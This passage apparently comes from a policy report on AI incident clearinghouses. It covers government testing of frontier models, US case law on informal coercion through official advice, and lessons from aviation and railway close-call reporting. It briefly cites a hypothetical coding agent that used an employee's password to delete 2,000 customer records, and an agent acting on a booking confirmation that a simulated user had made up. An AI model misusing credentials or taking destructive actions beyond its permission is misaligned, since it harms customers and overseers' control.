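The simulated user also introduced errors. In a flight-booking task, an agent said it could not find the confirmed booking, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times, which the agent then used. A clearinghouse that received only the final score could not detect this.

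### Combining the results

These results show that a clearinghouse cannot use a single formula to convert one laboratory's scores into another's. On Singapore's tasks, Model B scored 23 points lower in Korea than in Singapore, Model A scored less than two points lower, and Model C scored more than three points higher.

A statistical model can account for some differences between set-ups. For the hacking exercises, Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In simplified form, their model estimates:

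log-odds of success = benchmark + task + model + tokens + tools + instructions + temperature + (model × temperature)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each of the other terms represents the effect of one part of the test. The last term lets temperature affect one AI model more than another, as it did with E and F.

To pool results obtained in different ways, a public body needs overlapping tests. If one institute tests only Model A with safeguards off and another tests only Model B with them on, no calculation can separate the effect of the safeguards from the difference between the models. A clearinghouse could ask every institute to run a few shared tasks on the same models, under more than one set-up. This would take far fewer resources than making them all use identical software.

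When the tests don't overlap enough, a clearinghouse can still compare conclusions. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks an agent for a supplier's identity and prices, which it must not disclose. Models A and C met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs but were never fully safe. In Korea's runs, they did most of the task correctly but were fully safe at most 20% of the time. The percentages differ, but both institutes found that agents can serve a customer well while giving away protected information. A business could respond by restricting what its agent can look up, even without knowing whether the agent uses Model A or C.

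### What government testers do now

CAISI, the US testing office, works under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so its scores may not match those of testers who use the public product.

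Experts from across government can take part in CAISI's tests and comment on them, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The public sees much less, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so developers may get suggested fixes but remain free to reject them.

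Executive Order 14409, which created the software-flaw clearinghouse, also set up a second route in Section 3. It required agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities by August 1, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

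According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), officials can withhold the results as classified, and nondisclosure rules protect the developer's secrets. Section 3 mainly covers identifying powerful models and arranging early access, and legal summaries mention no duty to suggest fixes or adopt them. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the benchmark, but it also prevents outside testers from repeating the test or combining its scores with their own.

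The UK AI Security Institute has published more. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies have since said they changed their safeguards after the institute reported weaknesses to them. The institute still depends on developers for early access, so a company that dislikes a published report could refuse access next time.

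The international network published its 2025 tests of AI agents without naming the models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the purpose as aligning how members test agents, and most of its recommendations are for testers. The hacking exercises used openly released models, which anyone can test without the developer's permission. A developer can demand a say over publication in return for access to an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with METR.

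### Information, a weak gate or an informal licence

None of these testers has general legal power to block a release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that voluntary testing is useful anyway. If CAISI found that a new model was unusually good at hacking, the federal cybersecurity agency could help governments and companies prepare before the model was released. Testing might also help developers avoid a public backlash and stricter legal requirements.

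This argument depends on the warning reaching people who can use it in time. Thirty days is short, since organisations typically take longer to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Operators of critical systems might get more time if the developer released the model to them before the public. A classified finding would help them only if officials turned it into advice they could share.

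*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway wrote it in May, before the order, about a proposal for officials and industry executives to design the review together. She also doubts that CAISI is independent, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government.

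But the independent laboratories she proposes could not block a release either. They would test models and publish their methods and results, and the consequences would come from public reaction. Her stronger objection is therefore that the current system is secretive and close to industry. A clearinghouse could address much of this by publishing results that the tested company cannot veto.

A third view is that the order creates an informal licence, although the order states, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, another law firm titled its analysis *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, and TechTarget questions whether review will be voluntary in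 practice for companies that have or want federal contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out that the government also has a say in which firms receive early access. After the Fable 5 episode, which came ten days after the order, a developer might reasonably agree to a test just to stay on good terms with officials.

The last two criticisms could both be right, but about different companies. A developer with large federal contracts may feel unable to refuse a test or ignore a bad result, while one with no government business may be able to do either with few consequences. Where advice becomes unlawful coercion is a separate legal question, but CAISI could easily collect some of the relevant facts. It has announced how many evaluations it has completed, and it could also publish how many developers declined a test,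 how many changed or delayed a model after one, and how many released a model despite a serious warning.

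## When does informing a developer become directing it?

Informing a developer is hard to distinguish from directing it in practice, because whether a sentence is advice or a threat can depend on which office sends it. Even counting incidents may influence how the companies that report them behave.

### Five cases

Directing here means command or pressure aimed at a developer's safety practice. A command is a legal order with a penalty for disobedience. Pressure is a threat, or a benefit that an official will grant only if the developer does what the official wants. Influence is a change in conduct caused by information alone. Whether influence should also count as directing needs a separate argument.

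Take the invented coding agent that found an employee's password and deleted 2,000 customer records. Suppose a clearinghouse has collected 20 reports of coding agents misusing passwords. Officials could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Publish monthly totals of password misuse | Nothing from the government | Influence, if it has any effect |
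| Publish a ranking of named developers | Lost customers | Influence, unless officials attach contracts or penalties to the ranking |
| Send an alert that suggests giving each agent its own limited password | Nothing from the sender | Influence |
| Send the same alert from an agency that can also fine developers | Perhaps closer scrutiny or a fine | Depends on the context |
| Demand that a developer repair its agent | A legal penalty, or whatever else the official could plausibly do | Command if a law backs the demand, otherwise usually pressure |

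Monthly totals affect developers least, as long as readers cannot tell whose incidents they are. If only one company released a new coding agent in May and the total tripled in June, readers could link the increase to that company, and the total would affect it much as a ranking would.

A low ranking can cost a developer more than a fine would, but the government takes nothing away, and customers decide whether to leave. If a government department announces that it will buy only from the three top-ranked developers, the government is making that decision too. The department may have good reasons to prefer safer products, but a developer now has to satisfy an official measure to keep its government contract.

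The developer can still choose how to respond to the alert. It could stop its agents from reading old files instead of doing what the alert suggests, or decide that its product does not have the problem. The alert might still put some pressure on the developer, because a customer who later sued could show that the developer had read the warning and done nothing. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to take the clearinghouse's suggestions seriously, even though the clearinghouse had made no threat.

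Demanding repairs is the clearest case of directing a developer, even when no statute supports the demand, as with the White House task force's demands to Anthropic in October 2026.

An alert from an agency that can fine developers is the hardest case. A good test is whether a reasonable developer, knowing the agency's powers and past behavior, would expect the agency to act against it for ignoring the alert. This is better than judging by the official's intention, which would miss pressure from officials who meant to help, or by the recipient's feelings, which would count a harmless notice as a threat if one recipient was unusually anxious. American courts use much the same test to decide whether officials have coerced someone into suppressing speech.

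### Three cases on informal coercion

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could not punish anyone. The commission reviewed books and magazines and wrote to distributors to name the ones it found objectionable for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied paperbacks to most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission asked for the firm's cooperation, usually mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions, and said that the local police had the list too. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles and sent its staff to collect unsold copies from shops.

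Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but found that it had not complied voluntarily. The notices were "phrased virtually as orders", and people do not lightly disregard a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. The Court also objected that publishers had no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books, and that no judge reviewed the list.

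The decision did not forbid official advice. In a footnote, the Court contrasted the commission's notices with a bulletin of specifications from a state superintendent of weights and measures, which an earlier ruling had treated as purely advisory. Justices Clark and Harlan, writing separately, read the decision as leaving the commission free to publish its findings and send them to publishers and distributors, which is close to what a clearinghouse does. But neither spoke for the majority, and Harlan dissented.

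The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The defendant, Maria Vullo, was a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers, and from January 2027 it will house the office that receives AI incident reports. Vullo had been investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members, some of which broke New York law.

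According to the NRA's complaint, which the Court had to treat as true at that stage, Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018. She told them that the department would be less interested in technical violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks two nearly identical guidance letters, encouraging them to review their relationships with the NRA and manage their "reputational risks". Lloyd's cut ties with the NRA within weeks.

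An appeals court had found the letters even-handed and their tone unthreatening. The justices unanimously overturned its decision because it had read the letters separately from the meeting. To bring a claim of this sort, a plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts commonly look at four things:

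- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The Supreme Court called such considerations helpful guideposts, and none of them settles a case alone. Courts admit that the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Authority matters because people find it harder to ignore someone who can hurt them. In the Court's example, a local group would take a strongly worded letter more seriously from a federal prosecutor than from a school board in another state.

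The Court also accepted the federal government's argument that an official who promises to overlook violations in return for compliance can be as coercive as one who threatens to prosecute. An official who offered to overlook a late incident report if the developer retrained its model would therefore be applying pressure, even though the developer would gain from the bargain.

Suppose an agency that can fine developers issues the alert about passwords, suggesting separate passwords in neutral language and mentioning no consequences. Under these factors, the wording suggests persuasion, although the agency's power to fine suggests coercion. If the agency had told developers in private a week earlier that it would go easier on "cooperative" companies, a reasonable developer would read the same alert differently. An outsider who saw only the published alert would miss this, as the appeals court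 did with Vullo's letters.

A ranking looks safer under this case law. The *Vullo* opinion cites a 1991 appeals decision, *Penthouse v. Meese*, in which the judges very much doubted that official criticism violates anyone's free-speech rights when the government threatens no sanction. By that reasoning, officials could publicly embarrass a developer as long as they threatened no sanction.

The third case, the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), comes closest to the work of a clearinghouse. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some of those officials worked at CISA, which now helps run the software-flaw clearinghouse. Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded other people's reports of false election information to the platforms. It typically told them that it would take no action, "favorable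 or unfavorable", based on how they handled the reports.

White House officials wrote to the same companies in a very different tone. One, who felt Facebook was not open enough about vaccine misinformation, wrote that officials had been considering their options. Others raised possible changes to antitrust law and to the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. A platform that read CISA's disclaimer would have had to decide how far to rely on it while another part of the same government was discussing the platform's legal protections. A clearinghouse could face the same problem because its promises can cover only its own conduct, not the president's.

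The Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue, so it did not decide whether any of these messages were coercive. To win an order against future pressure, they needed to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a government defendant's actions. They failed partly because the platforms had what the Court called "independent incentives" to moderate posts, and had begun to restrict some of the plaintiffs' posts before the disputed messages started.

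Proving that a clearinghouse had steered an AI developer would be hard for the same reason. If a company gave its agents limited passwords a month after the alert, it might have acted because of the alert, because a customer complained, or because its engineers had already planned the change.

The ruling also makes it harder for anyone other than the pressured company to sue. Sperry (2024) concludes in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that, in practice, nobody may be able to challenge such pressure unless the companies go to court. An AI developer that wants federal contracts or fears export controls has good reasons not to sue. Users who disliked a change to a model would struggle to show that the government had caused it. A scarcity of lawsuits would therefore be weak evidence that officials were only informing developers.

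### Safety practices that are not speech

All three cases are about freedom of speech under the First Amendment. In a separate opinion in *Vullo*, Justice Jackson stressed that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. Governments routinely use coercion to enforce laws, so a court must also ask how the coercion harmed someone's speech.

Many safety practices have little to do with speech. If an official coerced a company into disconnecting its test machines from the internet, the official might lack the legal power to do so, but the company would struggle to argue that the connection was part of its expression. A demand to change what a model says about elections would involve speech much more directly, though a court would still have to decide whether the model's answers are anyone's speech and, if so, whose.

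The First Amendment can still apply when an official targets ordinary business practices, if the motive is to punish speech. The Supreme Court rejected Vullo's argument that she had targeted only business relationships, because the NRA alleged that she targeted them to punish its views. If an official demanded repairs from one developer because its chief executive had criticised the president, but not from a rival with the same fault, the developer could have a case even if the repairs were purely technical.

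For everything else, a company would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on how agencies make policy. An American agency that wants to issue a binding regulation must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. It can issue guidance without doing so, because guidance is supposed to leave people free to act differently. Courts can strike down guidance that is really a regulation in disguise, but few of these disputes reach a court. Judges mostly look at whether a document uses mandatory words such as "shall" or optional ones such as "may", so an agency with careful lawyers can choose the optional words.

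### Why companies follow advice they are free to ignore

Judges who study the wording of a document learn little about why companies obey it. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo asked the people involved. In research for an American government advisory body, he interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation, including medicines, banking, aviation and workplace safety. About half worked in industry and a quarter in agencies, and most of the others came from unions and campaign groups.

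Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming practical pressure to follow guidance that is not legally binding. He traced most of it to the way laws set up the relationship between companies and agencies, and very little to officials who secretly meant to coerce anyone. He identified four sources of pressure, and each can be compared with the position of a frontier AI developer in the United States:

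| Source of pressure | How it works | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A company that needs a permit will do whatever seems likely to get it sooner | No general licence to release a model, although New York will require large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file |
| Frequent contact | A closely watched company will break some rule eventually, so it builds up goodwill by following advice | Regular for companies that give CAISI early access to their models |
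| Compliance staff | Employees whose careers depend on good relations with the agency argue for following its advice | Likely to grow as state laws add reports, frameworks and audits |
| Cost of an enforcement case | Companies fear being caught, the expense of defending themselves, and the penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue |

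On this comparison, California's emergency office should exert little pressure, because it does not approve or inspect anything and cannot fine developers. A federal testing office could exert more, even without the power to fine, because it deals with the same few companies before every major release. The federal government also buys their products and controls their exports. A developer might follow the testing office's suggestions to stay on good terms with the rest of the government, much as a bank follows its examiners' suggestions.

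Parrillo's best evidence that official advice does not always bind comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA approves nothing in advance. In the states where it does its own inspections, it has so few inspectors that interviewees estimated the average employer could expect a visit once every 70 to 140 years. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said that the average construction company or manufacturer would follow its guidance "not at all". By contrast, a former mine-safety official said that inspectors visited each mine four times a year and that mines received guidance constantly as part of normal business.

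These interviews suggest that a clearinghouse can avoid pressuring developers if it has no powers and little contact with them, but many will then ignore its alerts. A developer's size may also affect how it responds. A former deputy head of OSHA said that the agency's guidance had a "profound" influence on the Fortune 100 companies he advised, and that smaller companies complied less. Another lawyer thought the largest companies knew more about safety than OSHA did and became frustrated with the faults in its guidance. Frontier developers probably resemble these large companies, with enough staff to read every alert and enough expertise to reject a poor one.

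Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, so they do not represent all companies. He did not measure how often firms followed guidance, and several OSHA interviewees said that nobody knows. He did the interviews in 2016 and 2017, well before any AI incident law existed. His four sources are a good guide to where pressure is likely, but they can't show how much pressure a particular AI office exerts.

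An agency could relieve the pressure by letting companies depart from its advice when they have a good reason. Parrillo explains why even well-meaning officials find this hard. If an agency let one developer skip separate passwords, rival developers would complain of favouritism or ask for the same exception. He recommends "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing and extends it to similar cases. This takes staff and money, because somebody has to assess every request and a senior official often has to approve it.

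A clearinghouse that only sends suggestions has no exceptions to grant, because companies need exceptions only when an office can penalise them for ignoring its suggestions. Parrillo's findings therefore support the view that an alert from an agency that can fine companies will often be pressure, even if the official who wrote it didn't intend it to be. This makes the earlier definition of pressure slightly too narrow, because a threat that follows from an agency's powers and habits can be as effective as one an official states.

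### Does collecting reports always steer?

A more radical objection applies even to a body with no powers at all. It runs as follows:

1. A clearinghouse has to define which events to report.
2. Developers then build monitoring to detect those events.
3. Whatever the clearinghouse counts and publishes attracts effort.
4. The clearinghouse therefore shapes how developers practise safety, whatever it says about leaving them free.

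A clearinghouse must define incidents to count them, but deciding what to record does not decide what is safe. A hospital that keeps a register of patients' falls has not declared infections harmless. California does not require a report of stolen model weights until someone is hurt, but a sensible security team would still guard the weights. A clearinghouse can also reduce the influence of its definition by accepting reports that fit none of its categories. This argument is weaker when a company treats the legal definition as a list of everything that matters, perhaps because its managers fund only work that the law requires.

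Whether a duty to report leads developers to monitor depends on how the law is written. A duty to report only what a company already knows does not require it to look for incidents, and could give it a reason not to. Developers also have their own reasons to watch for password misuse, since an agent that deletes a customer's records may lose them the customer. When monitoring reveals an incident, the developer still decides what to change.

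Engineers' time is limited. If a developer with ten safety engineers moves three of them from testing for deception to logging passwords because passwords are reportable, the reporting scheme has changed its safety work. A law that also required developers to be able to detect certain events would be a command about safety practice, even if the public called it a reporting rule.

The claim that published figures attract effort is the strongest part of the argument, at least for rankings. Nathan Cortez, an American law professor, argues in *Regulation by Database* (2018) that federal agencies increasingly publish unflattering data about private parties to change their behaviour as well as to inform the public. He adds that lawmakers and courts have paid too little attention to the safeguards this practice needs. A company in such a database may lose business over an entry that nobody has verified.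 The Supreme Court similarly criticised Rhode Island in 1963 for listing books without giving their publishers a hearing, although a database may carry no threat of prosecution.

A bad measure can also lead developers to put effort into the wrong things. Suppose Developer A has 100 incidents in a year and detects 80 of them, while Developer B has 300 and detects 60. If both report everything they detect, a ranking that favors fewer reports puts A below B, although B has three times as many incidents. A could improve its position by switching off some of its monitoring.

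How much a clearinghouse influences developers depends on what it publishes. An industry-wide total gives each developer little reason to change its behaviour, because one company's improvement barely changes the figure and outsiders can't see who made it. OSHA's experience also suggests that organisations often ignore even specific official advice when ignoring it has no consequences. Judging how much naming companies in published reports changes their conduct requires evidence from other industries.

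The argument therefore shows that collecting reports can influence developers, sometimes in ways the clearinghouse did not foresee, but it does not show that every clearinghouse commands or pressures them.

### Should influence count as directing?

There is a serious case for counting a clearinghouse's choice of reporting categories as direction. The important thing for the public is whether developers' safety work gets better or worse, and a category on a form could change that work as much as an order could. An order needs a legal basis and can be challenged in court, but a company that disliked the categories might have nothing to challenge, and the analyst who chose them is unelected.

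If influence counted as directing, any clearinghouse whose warnings had an effect would be directing developers. So would a newspaper that reported the password incidents, or a university that published a better way to limit an agent's access. The word would no longer distinguish companies that were persuaded to change from those that changed out of fear. It is therefore better to keep "directing" for command and pressure, and to treat influence as something a public body has to justify. For example, a clearinghouse that counts password misuse but not deception should be able to explain why.

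The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has drawn a similar distinction for decades. Under its rules, reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel can describe what would probably happen under different levels of emissions and what various measures would cost, but it does not tell governments which to choose. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them some control over where description ends and prescription begins.

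The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown doubt that scientific advisers can neatly separate informing from directing. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), they argue that scientists make choices involving values throughout an assessment, such as how much evidence is enough. These choices are too numerous and too deeply embedded in the research for scientists to hand them all back to policymakers.

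The decision to send an alert shows what they mean. Suppose 1,000 companies would each spend one working day checking their systems after an alert about passwords. If the problem is real, the alert would save companies losses worth 5,000 working days. If *p* is the probability that the problem is real, the alert is worth sending when:

*p* × 5,000 > 1,000, or *p* > 20%

Now suppose it would also spare the companies' customers losses worth another 5,000 days. If the clearinghouse counts those losses equally, the threshold falls to 10%. An analyst who thinks the probability is 15% has to decide whether customers' losses count before deciding whether the evidence is good enough. More data might change the 15% estimate, but it would not settle whether to count those losses.

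The IPCC's rule still has some value despite this criticism. An assessment can rest on value judgements and still leave the final decision to someone else. The judgements restrict readers less if the analysts state them, because a company that disagrees with the 10% threshold can then apply its own. Havstad and Brown's argument counts against any clearinghouse that claims to be neutral, but much less against one that claims only to leave developers free to decide.

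The closest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which about 100 experts assess the risks of general-purpose AI. Some 30 governments support it. Like the IPCC, it summarises the evidence without recommending particular policies. Summarising still involves choosing which risks to cover and how much space to give each, so the criticism of the IPCC applies to this report as well.

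Neither body is a perfect model for a clearinghouse, because both mainly inform governments, which then decide whether to regulate anyone. A clearinghouse writes to the companies whose conduct is at issue, and they need something more specific than an assessment of the field. If it followed the IPCC's rule strictly, it could report that three companies had given their agents separate passwords and had seen no further misuse in six months, but it could not advise others to do the same. That omission would matter little to a frontier developer with a large security team, but a small software firm with one engineer might prefer to be told what to do.

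## What has information without orders achieved in other industries?

Several industries have run schemes that share information without ordering anyone to change. Schemes that publish their information have the best evidence of changing conduct, though sometimes for the worse. Confidential schemes have uncovered many hazards that people then fixed, but it is much less clear whether this reduced accidents. Many organisations have refused to join voluntary schemes.

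When such a scheme works, it may be because people learned something new and acted on it, feared the reaction of customers, voters or the press, or feared a regulator that could punish them under some other law. Learning and publicity are forms of influence, but fear of a regulator can amount to pressure.

These explanations predict different things. If learning is enough, safety should improve even when nobody outside knows whose mistake it was. If publicity matters, the improvement should be largest where the most people see the results. If the regulator matters, conduct should change once the regulator gets the reports, even if customers were already getting them.

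| Scheme | Who sees the information | Main result | Explanation the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA, then everyone in de-identified form | Individual hazards fixed, effect on accidents unknown | Learning, with a regulator's help |
| Confidential railway reports | NASA, then a team at the railway | Fewer derailments at three of four pilot sites | Learning, but weakly |
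| Automated exchange of cyber threat data | Participating organisations | Sharing collapsed after 2020 | No success to explain |
| Accident investigators' recommendations | Everyone | Recipients act on about four in five | Publicity and regulators together |
| Breach reports to state attorneys general | The attorney general, sometimes the public | 10.1% fewer identity-theft complaints | A regulator |
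| Violation reports mailed to water customers | Every customer | 30–44% fewer violations | Publicity |
| Surgeons' report cards | Everyone | Healthier patients chosen for surgery, worse results for the sickest | Publicity, with harmful effects |

### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

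The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, it then asked NASA, a research body with no power to regulate or punish, to receive, analyse and de-identify the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

If a pilot climbs past an assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, although it may still record a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it applies only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and the date, which the pilot can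 use to prove that the report was on time, even after NASA has destroyed the original.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, may phone the reporter for details, and add the most useful cases to a public database. If a report describes a correctable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to correct it. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

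Many of these alerts concern small, specific problems. In 2023, Los Angeles International Airport responded to one by promising to repaint, enlarge and move a faded "X" that marked closed pavement. The FAA responded to another by correcting two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA could not have ordered either change, and the people responsible apparently had not noticed the problems, so these cases show that information alone can prompt action. But NASA chose them as examples of success, so they are not evidence of how often recipients act.

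NASA also credits the system with larger changes. It says ASRS contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule, a 1981 FAA regulation that bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA writes that the system's most visible successes usually lead to mandatory changes. Part of the system's record is therefore evidence that good information helps a regulator write good orders, but it doesn't show that orders are unnecessary.

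The FAA is also involved at the start of the process, because its promise not to punish pilots encourages them to report. Pilots value that promise only because the FAA could otherwise punish them. Without its power over licences, they would have less to fear from reporting but also less to gain. Publicity cannot explain why pilots report, because NASA keeps their names secret.

None of this shows how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls that number unknowable. The system opened to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of American airlines outside it to compare. An FAA official quoted by NASA said that voluntary reporting programmes had "significantly contributed" to the safety of commercial flying. That is plausible, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved since 1976, and better aircraft could explain most of the fall in the accident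 rate.

The number of reports also can't be used to measure danger. It fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, as the pandemic grounded flights, and was back up to 106,087 by 2023.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, though, so this figure is probably a poor guide to how many admit their own mistakes.

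### Four railway pilots

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railways, began testing a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). A railway worker who makes a mistake reports it to NASA, usually within three working days. If the report qualifies, neither the employer nor the FRA will punish the worker, and the FRA will generally not take action against the railway.

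NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the worker's identity, then sends a de-identified version to a review team at the railway. The team includes managers, union representatives and inspectors from the FRA, the regulator. It looks for the causes and recommends repairs, but the railway's management decides whether to make them.

The best evidence on accidents comes from the scheme's trial period at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) reported fewer derailments at three of the four sites, fewer injuries at one and fewer disciplinary hearings at two. Surveys and interviews suggested that safety culture had improved at all four. Derailments caused by human error fell by 41% at one site. At another, derailments fell by 30% and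 injuries by 18% when workers used the system heavily.

The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the measure. In a summary of midterm results at one site, the Federal Railroad Administration reported a 31% increase in the number of cars moved between incidents. A site that went from one incident per 100,000 cars to one per 131,000 would have about 24% fewer incidents per car.

Accidents were falling elsewhere too. Nationally, train accidents caused by human error fell 29%, from 1,047 in 2007 to 742 in 2014, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress. Almost no railways used C3RS during those years. The national count is not adjusted for traffic, which fell sharply in the recession, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it makes a 30% drop at one site less impressive, especially if that figure covers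 only the months when workers reported most. The 41% drop is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single site.

One detail does support the view that the reports themselves helped. At one of the pilot sites, workers most often reported "run-through switches", in which a train passes through a track switch set the wrong way and damages it. A worker who fears discipline may say nothing, and the damaged switch can then derail the next train. When workers were protected from discipline, they told their managers more often, and crews could repair the switches immediately. Derailments from this cause then fell significantly. Publicity is a poor explanation for the fall because the public did not know about the reports, and fear of the FRA is not a strong one because the scheme reduced the risk of punishment.

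Later comparisons are less informative. An FRA analysis from 2024 found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways after they joined, compared with 3% at other railways over the same period, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using FRA accident data in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*. They found lower accident rates among participants in some cases but not consistently over time, and could not separate the scheme's effect from that of other safety measures.

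Selection is also a problem, because the gap between 20% and 3% could reflect which railways joined as much as the effect of joining. Participants are mostly passenger lines and small freight lines, while the railways outside the scheme include the largest freight companies. Managers who volunteer for the scheme may also be the ones already working hardest on safety.

### What the railways did with the reports

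Multer and colleagues also sorted 232 fixes that railways said they had made in response to C3RS reports. Administrative changes, such as new procedures and training, made up 43.5%, while signs, notices and other communications made up 27.2%. Only 15.5% were engineering changes to equipment or track. Written communication was the most common single type, at almost 20%.

The figures do not prove that the repairs were weak, because a memo may be the right answer to a confusing rule. But the review teams often lacked the authority or money to do more. When a repair needed another department's budget, managers could delay or refuse it. This may be the main limit on advice from a body without powers, since people act on only the cheap suggestions.

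Nearly all the railways in the study also lacked a formal way to track whether a repair worked. The exception was Metro-North, a New York commuter railway, which had hired a manager to run the programme and analyse its data. Elsewhere, a team might notice that similar reports had stopped, but could not easily tell whether the danger had gone or workers had stopped reporting it.

One railway used C3RS reports to build training exercises in which workers acted out the events and got feedback from experienced colleagues, and other railways copied the idea. But GAO found that the FRA and NASA shared success stories only with participants, not with the rest of the industry, and that some of NASA's newsletters about broader trends were not public. Hundreds of railways outside the scheme could have used those lessons without submitting reports themselves.

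Many reports had too little detail to explain anything. One review team received a report that said only "I was speeding." For 73% of reports in the year to March 2022, NASA needed to phone the reporter, and it succeeded about 60% of the time. The small number of reports was also a problem. One passenger railway had received five since joining in 2019, and a small freight railway had received one.

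### Why most railways stayed out

By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 American railways had joined C3RS. They employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 workers who could have reported, or 23%. None of the seven largest freight railways, known as Class I railways, had joined.

GAO interviewed 14 railways that did not take part, including all seven of the largest. Ten said they already had their own reporting systems. Six disliked the limits on discipline, and some of their managers worried that workers would report mistakes just to escape punishment. Five said the information arrived too slowly, and five doubted it would stay confidential. One large railway feared that an FRA inspector who heard about its problems in a review meeting might use them in an inspection. The FRA and NASA said they knew of no breach of confidentiality.

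Two railways in the pilot, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, did not continue. One of them said its close calls did not seem to be decreasing. That is weak evidence against the programme, since a successful reporting system can lead people to report more close calls, but it was enough for managers who had to pay for the programme.

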